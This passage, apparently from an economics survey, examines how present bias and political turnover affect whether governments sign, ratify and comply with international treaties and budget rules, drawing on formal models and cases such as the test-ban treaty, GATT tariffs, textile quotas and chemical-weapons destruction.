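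Ratification by the last required state starts the delay for all parties. If the delay ends while that state's government is still in office, the government must meet the duty itself, but governments that ratified years earlier may have left office by then. The last states to ratify are likely to be the most reluctant, and they get the least favourable timing. A longer interval between the last ratification and the first duty would help them.

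### Treaties signed for an election

Some governments have a reason not to bind their successors, as Battaglini and Harstad describe in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2020). If every political party would comply with a treaty, voters have no reason to choose between parties on that issue, so an incumbent may prefer a treaty that only one party would honour.

Suppose that complying with a treaty has a net cost of 4 to a "green" party, 6 to the median voter and 9 to a "brown" party, and that a country faces a sanction if it breaks the treaty. A party complies if the sanction exceeds its net cost.

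| Sanction | Green party | Brown party | Median voter wants the country to | Party that gains votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Breaks | Breaks | Break | Neither |
| 4 to 6 | Complies | Breaks | Break | Brown |
| 6 to 9 | Complies | Breaks | Comply | Green |
| Above 9 | Complies | Complies | Comply | Neither |

A green incumbent would negotiate a sanction between 6 and 9, and a brown incumbent would negotiate one between 4 and 6. Both would sign treaties too weak to bind every successor.

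According to a Cornell University press release carried by Newswise, Battaglini and Harstad examined 31 major environmental agreements signed between 1976 and 2001, involving 151 countries. Most had no means of enforcement, and treaties signed by democracies were more likely to be weak. The release adds that the United States signed 11 agreements between 1989 and 2011 and ratified none within a reasonable time. That fits the theory, but the two-thirds Senate majority needed for ratification would produce the same pattern even if presidents sincerely wanted every treaty.

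Frequent turnover encourages signing under both theories, so the earlier finding that democracies join more treaties does not favour either one. Treaty strength can be used to distinguish them, because a government that wants to bind its successors should ask for strict enforcement, whereas one that wants to stand out from its rivals should avoid it. According to the press release, the evidence on strength favours the electoral theory for these agreements.

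An incumbent can also use the gap between signing and ratification to help it win re-election. Harstad and Kessler cite an extension by Spycher (2022), who calls this the "treaty as a trap". A brown government negotiates an unpopular treaty that it would not ratify but a green successor would. Voters who dislike the treaty then have a reason to re-elect the government that negotiated it. Signing therefore doesn't show that the government wants the treaty, and it leaves the treaty unratified on purpose.

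### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. Negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, ended in August 1996 without one. The UN General Assembly instead adopted the text by vote that September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026), and President Bill Clinton signed it two weeks later. By the thirtieth anniversary of his signature, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it (James Lindsay, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), but it is still not in force.

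The 44 states that must ratify are those that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine of these ratifications are missing, according to an Associated Press story in The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

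The states that have ratified cannot easily drop the clause, because the treaty allows them to propose amendments only after it has entered into force. Until then, they can meet and decide by consensus on ways to speed up ratification.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty failed in the United States mainly because the Senate disagreed with the administration that had negotiated it. Republican senators argued that a ban would hamper the modernisation of the American arsenal and that other countries would cheat undetected. In the 1999 vote, the treaty fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed. In Putnam's terms this was an involuntary defection, which can be explained without present bias.

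The conduct of two later presidents looks more like delay. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", then spent his effort on New START, a separate arms treaty with Russia, which the Senate approved after a draining campaign. Joe Biden supported the test ban but never pushed for a vote. But Lindsay attributes both choices to a lack of Senate votes, and a time-consistent president would also avoid a vote he expected to lose. Donald Trump's first administration openly declined to seek ratification, which reflected preference rather than delay.

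Even a state without present bias might delay ratifying this treaty, because ratification would change little at once. If the United States ratified, the treaty would still need ratification by eight other states to enter into force. Much of what the treaty was meant to provide already exists. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, and only North Korea has tested this century. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory organisation, told Elena Chernenko of the newspaper Kommersant, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that its network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories is more than 90% complete.

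Ratification would not bind successors very firmly either. Russia revoked its ratification, saying it was matching the United States. Even once the treaty is in force, a party can leave on six months' notice by stating that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty would therefore be less useful to a government that wanted to constrain its successors than the permanent treaties in the models.

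Waiting does have a drawback, because states can use the treaty's procedures to send inspectors to a suspected test site only after it enters into force. In late 2025, Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and said the United States would resume its own. His energy secretary denied any such plan, and no American test had followed by September 2026.

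## Compliance when the punishment lies in the future

Once a treaty is in force, each government in office decides whether to keep it. Most treaties have no outside enforcer, so the decision depends largely on what the other members will do after a breach. A treaty is self-enforcing if every member prefers keeping it to facing that response. Present bias makes self-enforcement harder, because a breach saves money today and the response comes later.

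### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states decide in every period whether to keep an agreement. Each gets R if both keep it and P if both break it. A state that breaks it while the other keeps it gets T, which is more than R. Each state responds to a breach by never cooperating again. A government that keeps the agreement then expects R in every period, and one that breaks it expects T now and P in every later period. Under β–δ discounting, keeping it is better if

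δ ≥ (T − R)/((T − R) + β(R − P))

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a state that breaches gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later period. The table shows the lowest δ at which the agreement holds, first when the other state responds in the next period and then when it takes a period longer to notice.

| β | Response after one period | Response after two periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
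| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A faster response matters even more. If the other state notices halfway through the period and stops cooperating at once, the cheater gets 5 for half the period and 1 for the other half. That averages 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. A breach then gains nothing at any β, because β doesn't reduce losses within the current period.

The general theory of such games comes from Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*. They summarise a player's weight on the future in an effective discount factor, βδ/(1 − δ + βδ). For β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 this is 0.82, so the player resists a breach about as well as a time-consistent player with a discount factor of 0.82. They prove that present-biased players can never sustain more outcomes than time-consistent players with the same effective factor. They also show that any path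 successive governments would follow can be supported so that today's government doesn't want a successor to depart from it. This works by answering every breach with the worst continuation available, so that no breach brings a later reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, more bias always shrinks the set of sustainable outcomes. Chade and colleagues prove that this is true whenever the worst punishment that others can inflict on a player is also an equilibrium of the one-period game. It can fail otherwise. In one of their games, with δ = 0.7, a player is punished by having to accept −1 now and is rewarded later. If it refuses, it gets 0 now and only 2/11 in each later period. The other player can hold it down to the value of refusing, but no lower. That value is 0.1 per period on average at β = 11/21, and about 0.104 at β = 12/21, because the player gives later payoffs more weight. The less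 biased player is therefore harder to punish, and some outcomes that depended on the harsher punishment can no longer be sustained. In a variant of the game, these include outcomes that are efficient for the two players together.

### Punishments harsher than ending cooperation

Parties to an agreement may want a punishment harsher than a return to non-cooperation. Usually this means a period that hurts everybody, such as a price war, followed by a recovery that rewards those who carried out the punishment. Present-biased players give the recovery less weight, so they will only carry out a mild version.

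Obara and Park (2015), in *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, work out how mild. Let π be what a player gets by going along with the costly period, and π* what it would get by refusing. For very patient players, the average payoff under a given punishment approaches

π* + (1/β − 1)(π* − π)

and the harshest punishment is the one that makes this smallest. With β = 1 the second term disappears. Take two firms that sell the same product, where the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 minus their total output. Each earns 16 per period if they compete and 18 if they collude. Obara and Park's formula gives these averages for a firm under the harshest punishment:

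| β | Average profit per period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 14.4 |

At β = 0.5, the firms can make a cheater only slightly worse off than ordinary competition would. More patience doesn't help, since these figures already assume a δ close to 1. (Obara and Park write in their introduction that the worst payoff rises with β, but in their later results it falls, as it does here.) Even a mild bias of β = 0.9 removes half of the threat.

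When the bias takes more than one period to fade, the harshest punishment can alternate between good and bad periods forever. Obara and Park also find that if periods become shorter while the bias lasts the same calendar time, the harshest punishment among those that ease over time approaches what it would be without the bias. The bias therefore weakens the threat of punishment less in a group that can respond within weeks than in one that meets every few years.

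### When members keep a deep agreement

Harstad and Kessler consider a simpler punishment. If a member of a deep agreement falls short of its obligation, the others may go back to business as usual from the next period on.

They don't state it, but their payoffs imply that a government's gain from a breach is 1/β times the treaty's value to it per future period, whatever the number of members or the spillovers. In the running example, with β = 0.8, business as usual at 10 units and a spillover ratio of 0.1, each of four members owes 16.25 units. A government that does only 10 gains 19.5 in its own period, which is 1.25 times the 15.6 that the treaty is worth to it in each future period. If the other members are certain to abandon the treaty for good after a breach, the government therefore complies when δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1/β, or δ(1 + β) ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9 this requires a β of at least 0.11.

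Deterring a breach usually doesn't require the treaty to collapse permanently. Suppose that after a breach all members return to business as usual for a fixed number of periods, then resume the treaty. At δ = 0.9, a suspension of two periods is enough to deter a breach at β = 0.8, three periods at β = 0.5 and eight at β = 0.2. A suspension of one period never works, even for a time-consistent government. These results assume that members would carry out the suspension instead of agreeing to forget the breach, which is doubtful if they are also inclined to postpone jointly.

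If retaliation is certain, then, present bias only weakens compliance. Bias can help when the other members may not react. Harstad and Kessler let q be the probability that they abandon the treaty after a breach. Otherwise they carry on as before and never react. The agreement is self-enforcing if

(1 − q)(m − 1)ε/γ ≤ [(δ(1 + β) − 1)/(2δ)] × [(1 + (m − 1)ε/γ)/β − 1]

The left side is the gain from free-riding on members who don't react, which grows with the number of members and with spillovers. On the right, a lower β shrinks the first bracket, because retaliation lies in the future, and enlarges the second, because a treaty that binds successors is worth more to a biased government.

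A breach ends this commitment even if no other member reacts, because the country's later governments then have no reason to resume the duty. A time-consistent government would be glad to escape the duty while the others kept theirs, but a present-biased one would regret losing the commitment, provided that the treaty asks for little more than it already wanted from its successors. In the model, it regrets the loss even if the others keep complying, as long as (m − 1)ε/γ is below 1 − β. With β = 0.5 and ε/γ = 0.1, that covers treaties with up to five members.

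Harstad and Kessler plot their condition for q = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and a spillover ratio of 0.1. In this case it reduces to

m ≤ 1 + 10(9β − 1)(1 − β)

which is hump-shaped in β. The table sets it beside the limits on membership, both as Harstad and Kessler state them and as their payoffs imply, and adds two other values of q.

| β | Will join, stated bound | Will join, from the payoffs | Will comply, q = 0.4 | Will comply, q = 0.5 | Will comply, q = 0.6 |
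|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | none | none | any number |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 8 | any number |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 13 | any number |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 176 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 11 | none | none | none |

At q = 0.5, fewer moderately biased states would join a treaty than would comply with it, so willingness to join limits its size. At β = 0.2, ten states would join a binding treaty but only seven would comply, so compliance sets the limit instead. Below β = 0.11, no treaty can be sustained at any q.

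The gain from mild bias depends heavily on q, though. A time-consistent government complies in a treaty of any size once q reaches 1/(2δ), which is 0.56 here, so at q = 0.6 bias only does harm. The plotted case lies just below this threshold. Harstad and Kessler's condition for mild bias to help is that (m − 1)ε/γ is at most (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 this limit is 8, which allows up to 81 members if ε/γ is 0.1 and nine if it is 1. At δ = 0.6 the limit is only 0.5, which allows up to six members if ε/γ is 0.1.

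The result also depends on the assumption that if the other members let one breach pass, they will let all later ones pass too. Suppose instead that each breach has a separate probability q of ending the treaty, and that the country resumes compliance if the treaty survives. With the same payoffs, the country then complies if β ≥ (1 − δ)/(qδ). With q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 this is β ≥ 0.22, whatever the number of members, and a time-consistent government complies most readily. This version seems closer to how states treat one another, since a government that ignored one violation may well react to the next. If so, the claim that present bias makes treaties more robust loses most of its support.

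The plotted case for a fully global problem is discouraging on either view of membership. With a ratio of 1 and q = 0.5, a two-member treaty holds if β is between about 0.26 and 0.85, and a three-member treaty never holds.

### Breaking a convention

Harstad and Kessler assume that no other member reacts when a government breaches a convention. They still call any convention no stricter than α*, the strictest duty a government will sign, self-enforcing "by construction", arguing that a government that withdraws is worse off afterwards whatever the others do.

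This is correct if a withdrawal takes effect only in the next period. The government in office must then carry out its own duty anyway, and all it can decide is whether to release its successors, which it doesn't want to do. It is not correct if the government can simply stop complying today. The derivation that follows is not Harstad and Kessler's, though it uses their payoffs. A duty of (1 + α) times business as usual costs the government in office (b/2)(αa₀)² more than it returns at home, where a₀ is business-as-usual restraint. If a breach ends the country's membership for good, the government compares this immediate saving with the lost commitment, and it complies only if

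α ≤ 2δ(1 − β)/(1 − δ + δβ)

At δ = 0.9 and β = 0.8, this limit is 0.44, whereas α* is 0.5. A government bound to 15 units, the strictest duty it would have signed, gains 12.5 by breaking it and loses nothing later, because a convention at α* was worth zero to it. At 14 units, it would gain 8 from a breach but lose 14.4 in later periods, so it complies. The gap is wider for impatient governments. With δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.22. The limit is the same for a government that ratifies without a notice period, because continuing a duty today and taking it on today are the same choice.

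The assumption that a breach ends membership for good is strong, because in Harstad and Kessler's convention a country can sign at any time. If the next government signs again, its signature binds only from the following period, so the breaching government loses one period of commitment. The limit then falls to 2δ(1 − β)/(1 + δβ), which is 0.21. The government wanted its successors to restrain themselves by 12.5 units, but a convention with open readmission can hold them to only about 12.1. If a breach has no effect on membership and the next government is bound as before, the government loses nothing by breaching and will keep no duty above business as usual. The table gives the strictest duty a government with δ = 0.9 will keep, with business as usual at 10 units.

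| What follows a breach | β = 0.8 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate breach impossible, withdrawal takes a period | 15 | 30 |
| Membership lost for good | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| Five periods without the commitment | 13.7 | 23.0 |
| One period without the commitment | 12.1 | 16.2 |
| Next government bound as before | 10 | 10 |

The other members have no reason to refuse to take the country back, because each of them gains from its restraint and readmission changes none of their own duties. A convention that readmits any country that signs therefore has nearly the same weakness as a domestic rule, which the next government can restart after a breach. A fixed waiting period before readmission would help, but the members would have to enforce it against their own interest.

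### Notice periods

If a deep agreement requires at least one full period's notice before withdrawal, the decision to leave is the same as the original decision to join, so no state leaves a coalition that was stable when it formed.

A shorter notice period does much less. Suppose a period is a four-year term and a government that breaches loses only one period of commitment. At β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, a one-year notice period raises the strictest sustainable duty from 12.1 units to about 12.4, because the government that gives notice still escapes three quarters of its own burden. A government can also ignore the notice clause. With the duty of 15 units, it will comply with the clause only if breaking it brings a penalty worth at least 12.5 within the same term.

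Designers who expect exits may prefer to ask for less at the start. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) models a country that is unsure of its future domestic politics. This uncertainty makes an agreement attractive but also creates the risk that the country will later renege. In the model, the possibility of exit lowers the optimal initial degree of cooperation, though never so far that exit becomes impossible. The later government reneges because circumstances have changed, not because of present bias.

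### Budget rules that must enforce themselves

Governments also break budget rules that earlier governments set. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, cite International Monetary Fund data showing that 92 countries had fiscal rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990, and that governments comply only about half the time. Breaches are more common where legal and political institutions are weak, where the limits are strict, and after a shock to the budget.

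As in their earlier model, only the present-biased government knows how badly it needs to spend, but here society can enforce the budget rule only with penalties that have a maximum size and that hurt society as well. Suppose a government with logarithmic payoffs must divide a fixed sum between this period and the next, under a balanced-budget limit. Ordinary spending needs have a weight of 1, and an emergency raises this to 1.5. With β = 0.5 and no other discounting, the government keeps to the limit in ordinary times if a breach would cost it at least 16% of next period's spending. In an emergency, the penalty has to reach 41%. With β = 0.8, 13% is enough even in an emergency. Present bias weakens enforcement because it makes overspending more tempting and leads the government to discount the penalty.

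If the maximum penalty is too small, society has to choose between a loose spending limit that the government always keeps and a tighter one that it breaks in emergencies. Halac and Yared show that the tighter limit can be better when emergencies are rare. Society then expects breaches in emergencies but must still penalize them, because otherwise the government would overspend in ordinary times too. If emergencies become more likely, the best limit is looser and breaches are rarer. When penalties become harsher, society should also tighten the limit.

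Halac and Yared also find that the best rule uses either no penalty or the largest one available. This result depends on the penalty hurting both sides. If it hurt only the government, graded penalties would be better and, with a wide enough range, could achieve the ideal outcome. A treaty whose sanction is its own collapse hurts both sides, while one that makes a late state pay the others is closer to a penalty that hurts only the government.

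The penalty may be a change in how later governments behave. Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, and the next administration went on ignoring it. Halac and Yared treat this as an informal penalty, because a government that cares about the future dislikes the later overspending that its breach sets off. But nobody can force later governments to overspend, or to stop. Halac and Yared (2017), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement*, study rules in which governments must also choose to carry out the punishment. The worst punishment under these rules is a limit on surpluses, which pushes the government to overspend. Once a government has respected that limit, fiscal discipline returns. In Obara and Park's punishments, players likewise accept a bad spell because it leads back to something better.

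A present-biased government may not find a punishment period of overspending very bad, because it gets to overspend while in office and the harm comes from its successors' overspending. The same is true when a treaty lapses into business as usual. Each government in power during the lapse saves the cost of meeting its obligations, but loses the benefit of restraint by later governments and other countries.

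### Credibility at home and abroad

The models so far treat a government's credibility with other states separately from its credibility at home. Conconi and Perroni link the two. A government may promise firms a high emissions tax so that they invest in clean technology, but, as with the capital taxes discussed earlier, it is tempted to break the promise once they have invested. If it does, firms stop trusting it, and in Conconi and Perroni's framework other countries may stop cooperating as well.

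Linking an international agreement to a domestic promise can help a government keep both. Suppose, for example, that a government gains 3 now and loses 4 in each later period if it breaks a promise to firms, and gains 4 now and loses 3 in each later period if it breaks an agreement with another country. With β = 1 and δ = 0.55, a loss repeated in every later period is worth 1.22 times its per-period size today. Taken separately, the government would keep the promise to firms, since the later losses are worth 4.9 and the gain is only 3, but it would break the international agreement, since the later losses are worth 3.7 and the gain is 4. If breaking either one destroys both, the government compares a gain of 7 with a loss of 8.6 and keeps both.

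Now suppose a domestic law makes the tax impossible to cut. The promise to firms is then safe whatever the government does abroad. The threat of losing it no longer supports the agreement with the other country, so that agreement fails. This kind of case is behind the main result of *Do credible domestic institutions promote credible international agreements?* (Conconi and Perroni 2009), which is that governments may sustain efficient policies most easily when they cannot commit themselves at home.

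International agreements can also make domestic promises more credible. Conconi and Perroni (2003), in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and Domestic Policy Credibility*, study two countries that pollute each other and whose governments lack credibility with their own firms. If the countries deal with each other only once, any kind of coordination improves policy. If they deal with each other repeatedly, Conconi and Perroni find that the spillovers between them can allow the governments to overcome the domestic credibility problem.

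In Harstad and Kessler's model, too, a lack of commitment at home helps treaties, but mostly when spillovers are small. Conconi and Perroni find that it is more likely to help cooperation when spillovers are large, probably because each country then has more to lose if cooperation breaks down, and this larger loss can also sustain promises at home. Conconi and Perroni's result requires other countries to react reliably to a breach. Similarly, in Harstad and Kessler's condition, spillovers do not harm compliance when q = 1 and matter only when the other members might let a breach pass.

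## Evidence from past treaties and from officials

If governments use treaties to bind their successors, those that expect to lose office should sign more treaties and accept stricter ones, and the treaties should change what later governments do. Officials should also prefer duties that begin after they leave office, and governments should want to postpone a duty when it falls due even if nothing has changed since they agreed to it. Researchers have gathered some evidence on the first two predictions. Experiments with officials have measured their patience but not their views on start dates, and the evidence on postponement consists of case histories.

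### Who signs

Eric Neumayer's 2002 cross-country study found that democracies sign and ratify more multilateral environmental agreements than autocracies, belong to more environmental organisations and protect a larger share of their land. Battaglini and Harstad's data also show that democracies join more environmental treaties, a pattern Harstad and Kessler attribute to political turnover.

Regime type is a poor stand-in for turnover, however. In their formula, β depends on a party's chance p of holding office and on Δ, the extra value of money to a party in power. With b = 1, β is 0.8 for a democratic party with p = 0.5 and Δ = 0.4, and also for a dictator who has an 80% chance of staying in power but for whom money would be worth nothing after a fall (Δ = 1). Both would accept a convention up to 50% stricter than business as usual. A dictator with a 95% chance of staying and a Δ of 0.4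 would accept one only about 4% stricter. A test of the theory would have to measure how secure rulers are and how much they stand to lose, which a comparison of democracies with autocracies does not do.

In his survey, Harstad lists several other possible explanations, including lobbying and elections. He also argues that cooperation can help countries strengthen their democratic institutions. If so, some countries may be democratic partly because they joined treaties.

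Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse found that states in transition to democracy are more likely than others to join international organisations. They argue that new democratic leaders struggle to convince people that reforms will last, and that membership makes the reforms harder to reverse. This is self-commitment, but it does not require present bias, because the new government wants the reforms both now and later and fears a successor with different aims. Harstad and Kessler say in a footnote that a similar logic applies to a "green" government that worries about a "brown" successor.

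The date on which a treaty's obligations begin could distinguish present bias from fear of a successor with different aims. A government that fears its successor should accept obligations that begin at once, and may even act early, while a present-biased government would leave the cost to later ones. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad 2026), a review of 72 articles from 21 journals, describes a model by Urpelainen in which a green government adopts stronger policies now if it expects a brown one to replace it.

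Term limits are a sharper test than regime type because they directly change a leader's chance of staying in office. According to the review, DiLorenzo and Stone found that democratic leaders who face binding term limits tend to sign fewer environmental agreements. If p is the leader's own chance of holding office, the turnover theory predicts the opposite. For example, with b = 1 and Δ = 0.4, β falls from 0.8 to 0.6 when p falls from 0.5 to 0, and the strictest acceptable convention rises from 50% to 133% above business as usual. The finding can still be consistent with the theory if p is the party's chance of holding office, since the party may win again under a new leader. But it fits the electoral theory of weak treaties more easily, since a leader who cannot run again has less to gain from signing agreements to win votes.

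Signing dates would not help much, because the model does not generally predict that the most biased states sign first.

Signing a treaty is also weak evidence of what a government will go on to do. Sprinz and Tørstad report that democracies on average adopt more climate measures and make more treaty commitments, but that studies disagree about the results. Von Stein found better environmental outcomes where civil liberties are strong and worse ones where elections are free and fair, and Sanford found more deforestation where elections are competitive. Harstad and Kessler's model does not explain these findings by itself, because in the model a lower chance of re-election changes what a government wants from its successors but not what it does today.

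### Whether a treaty binds later governments

A state can use a treaty to commit itself only if signing binds it. The most direct evidence that signing can bind a government comes from American trade policy. Staiger and Tabellini's *Rules versus Discretion in Trade Policy* (1991) compares two ways in which the United States set tariffs.

The Tokyo Round was a set of negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) that ended in 1979. Governments agreed to cut tariffs by a common formula, and each then excluded some industries from the full cut. The cuts began in 1980 and took up to eight years, so firms and workers knew their industry's tariff well in advance. The escape clause lets a US president give temporary protection to an industry that imports have already injured. This protection comes up for review every year, and an industry that is denied it can usually apply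 again after a year.

Suppose that imports become cheaper and workers in a domestic industry lose income. A tariff helps them, but it also keeps people in an industry they would otherwise leave. A government takes this drawback into account if it sets the tariff before workers decide whether to leave, but ignores it if it sets the tariff afterwards, because the workers have already chosen. When the government decides afterwards, workers foresee the tariff and too many stay, so the country ends up with more protection than the government would have chosen in advance.

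Staiger and Tabellini therefore measured the cost by the industry's wage bill relative to consumption of its product. If GATT allowed the government to commit itself, a higher cost should have led to smaller exclusions in the Tokyo Round but made no difference under the escape clause.

They measured each exclusion as the gap between the actual new tariff and the one the formula would have given. The formula turned an old tariff of x% into 14x/(14 + x)%, so a tariff of 14% should have fallen to 7%. If it fell only to 11%, the exclusion was four percentage points. The table gives t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

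| | Tokyo Round exclusions | Escape-clause decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 201 industries with tariffs above 5% | 40 decisions, of which 15 gave protection |
| Predicted effect of the cost | Less protection | None |
| t-statistics for the cost, four versions of the test | 0.19, −2.34, −0.85, −0.93 | 2.39, 1.74, 1.47, 1.34 |
| t-statistic when the wage replaces the cost | −2.21 | −0.11 |

The results slightly favour the theory. The cost has the predicted effect in three of four versions of the Tokyo Round equation, but it is significant in only one. The result is clearer for the wage, which, under the theory, should also matter only with commitment. But the Tokyo Round equations explain at most 15% of the differences between industries. The escape-clause sample is small, and it counts each industry covered by a petition as a separate decision. Staiger and Tabellini called their results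 "far from conclusive".

Two economists commented on the study when it appeared. Richard Clarida had expected the data to reject the theory and partly changed his mind, though he wanted to see the results without the political variables. Michael Moore pointed out that Congress chooses how much discretion to give the president. If it allows more discretion where it wants more protection, the comparison would partly measure Congress's own desire for protection.

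*Do GATT Rules Help Governments Make Domestic Commitments?* (Staiger and Tabellini 1999) returned to the same comparison and reached a firmer conclusion, finding evidence that GATT rules helped the US government make commitments to its own private sector that it could not have made otherwise. *The Economics of GATT* (Staiger 1999) explains that the rules explicitly limited the government's ability to reverse a Tokyo Round decision, whereas the escape clause had no such limit.

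This study supports one link in Harstad and Kessler's argument, that an international agreement can make a domestic promise more credible. It is not evidence of present bias, because the government would face the same temptation with β = 1 once workers have made their choice.

It also does not show that governments sign trade agreements for this reason. Staiger describes a simpler motive, in which governments cut their own tariffs to get other countries to cut theirs. A large importer's tariff pushes part of its cost onto foreign exporters, so each government sets tariffs too high when it acts alone. On this account a government cuts its tariffs in exchange for access to foreign markets, whereas a self-committing government would see the cut as a benefit in itself. Staiger notes that negotiators treat their own cuts as concessions, which fits the market-access motive better. Governments can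 have both motives for the same agreement.

### What officials prefer

Harstad and Kessler treat governments as abstract decision-makers, but the people who negotiate and ratify treaties differ in how they weigh the future. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) measured patience and skill at strategic reasoning in 509 university students and 92 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress, senior officials and business strategists. The researchers then asked the participants about a hypothetical trade agreement.

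Participants chose how many countries to invite. They were told that more countries would cover more of world trade but would complicate the bargaining and might dilute the agreement. Patient students preferred larger negotiations. Participants also decided whether to ratify, after reading one of two versions of a sentence about enforcement. One version described an independent body that would promptly punish violators, and the other described no formal punishment. Enforcement made participants more willing to ratify, and skill at strategic reasoning had about twice as large an effect. The policy elite showed similar patterns.

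The result on patience is only limited evidence against the idea that present bias enlarges treaties, because participants chose how many countries to invite, whereas in the model the number of members depends on which states would gain by leaving. Patience was also a trait that participants already had, so it may be correlated with education or other traits that affect their view of treaties.

A more basic difficulty is that data on patience alone cannot test the theory, because having a low discount rate is different from having no present bias. Suppose two officials are each indifferent between $100 today and $125 in a year. The first may discount every year equally, with δ = 0.8 and β = 1, while the second may have δ = 1 and β = 0.8. If the choice is instead between $100 in one year and $125 in two, the first official is still indifferent, but the second prefers to wait. In Harstad and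 Kessler's model, the first would accept no convention stricter than business as usual, while the second would accept one up to 50% stricter.

Another experiment is more relevant to binding successors. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) surveyed 95 members of the American policy elite with an average of 22 years' experience in government, business or interest groups. They varied whether the agreement had formal enforcement and whether participants faced a 50% chance that their own country would later default.

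The risk of default made the participants significantly less willing to join. They disliked making a promise their country might break even when nobody could formally punish the breach, so formal enforcement did not explain their reluctance. The most patient participants reacted most strongly to the risk. Hafner-Burton and colleagues tentatively suggest that patient people care more about the long-term damage from a broken promise.

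This result counts against the view that leaders sign treaties lightly because breaking them has few consequences. It is also consistent with self-commitment, because a treaty is less useful for constraining successors if they may ignore it. In the running example, a government with β = 0.8 gains 2.5 per period from a binding duty of 12.5 units. If its successors have an even chance of ignoring the duty, the expected gain is 1.25, before counting any loss of reputation.

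But the experiment could not show whether officials value enforcement as a way of binding successors. Hafner-Burton and colleagues varied the risk of default separately from enforcement, so a stronger mechanism could punish a default but did not make one less likely. A government that wants to bind its successors would value enforcement for reducing that likelihood.

Neither experiment varied when the duties would begin. A direct test would present officials with an agreement whose other members will behave the same whether or not the United States joins, and vary whether its duties begin this year or after the next election. A present-biased official would often reject the early version and accept the late one, and would also welcome strict enforcement of the late one. Students would be an imperfect substitute for officials, since Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that policy elites tend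 to be more patient and more strategic.

### Duties that fell due

Governments have often agreed to costly duties with a date attached. The three cases below, all outside climate policy, ended differently.

| Agreement | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of textile quotas | 1 January 2005 | Quotas ended on the date, followed by new limits on China |
| Destruction of chemical weapons | 29 April 2007 | Extended to 2012; Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023 |
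| Basel rules on banks' trading risk | 1 January 2019 | Moved to 2022, then 2023; the European Union later chose 2026, then 2027 |

**Textiles.** For decades, rich countries limited imports of clothing and fabric from poorer ones. The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing, which took effect with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, gave them ten years to bring the sector under ordinary trade rules. At the start, each importer had to free products that made up 16% of its 1990 import volume, followed by a further 17% in 1998 and 18% in 2002. The remaining 49% could wait until the last day. Importers could choose which products to free first, and they mostly picked ones that their quotas had hardly restricted, so most of the real adjustment came on 1 January 2005.

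Such a schedule suits governments that want a reform but do not want to carry it out. As with other distant start dates, though, β–δ present bias does not explain why the delay was so long. Governments' gradually declining chances of staying in office might explain it, as might pressure from a well-organised industry. The need for time to adjust explains why there was a transition, but it explains less well why importers left so much of it to the end.

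The date nevertheless did not change. In 2004, textile associations in several countries campaigned for an extension to the end of 2007. But the agreement ruled out an extension, and the WTO normally decides by consensus, which gave exporters such as China and India a say. They had waited ten years for the benefit and had no reason to give it up. Only some of the parties wanted to wait, so this was not a case of joint postponement.

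When Chinese exports then rose sharply, the European Union and the United States each negotiated new limits with China in 2005. The EU limits ran to the end of 2007 and the US limits to the end of 2008. Both were possible because China had accepted a special safeguard on textiles when it joined the WTO in 2001. Governments did not know China would join in 2001 when they signed the agreement in 1994, but importers had had three years to prepare for its entry. The late limits were probably a response to concentrated job losses more than to anything governments learned in 2005.

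**Chemical weapons.** The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and gave states that possessed such weapons ten years to destroy them, with intermediate targets of 1%, 20% and 45%. Members could extend the final deadline to 29 April 2012 at the latest. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, reached the 1% target in 2003 instead of 2000. Russia and the United States both received extensions to 2012 and missed that date too. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

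Cost and technical difficulty explain much of this. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and relied partly on foreign aid. In the United States, residents near some sites opposed incineration, so the government had to develop and build plants that used other methods. States with small stockpiles came closer to meeting the timetable. Albania finished in July 2007, South Korea in 2008 and India in 2009. A time-consistent government that underestimated the task could have produced the same pattern.

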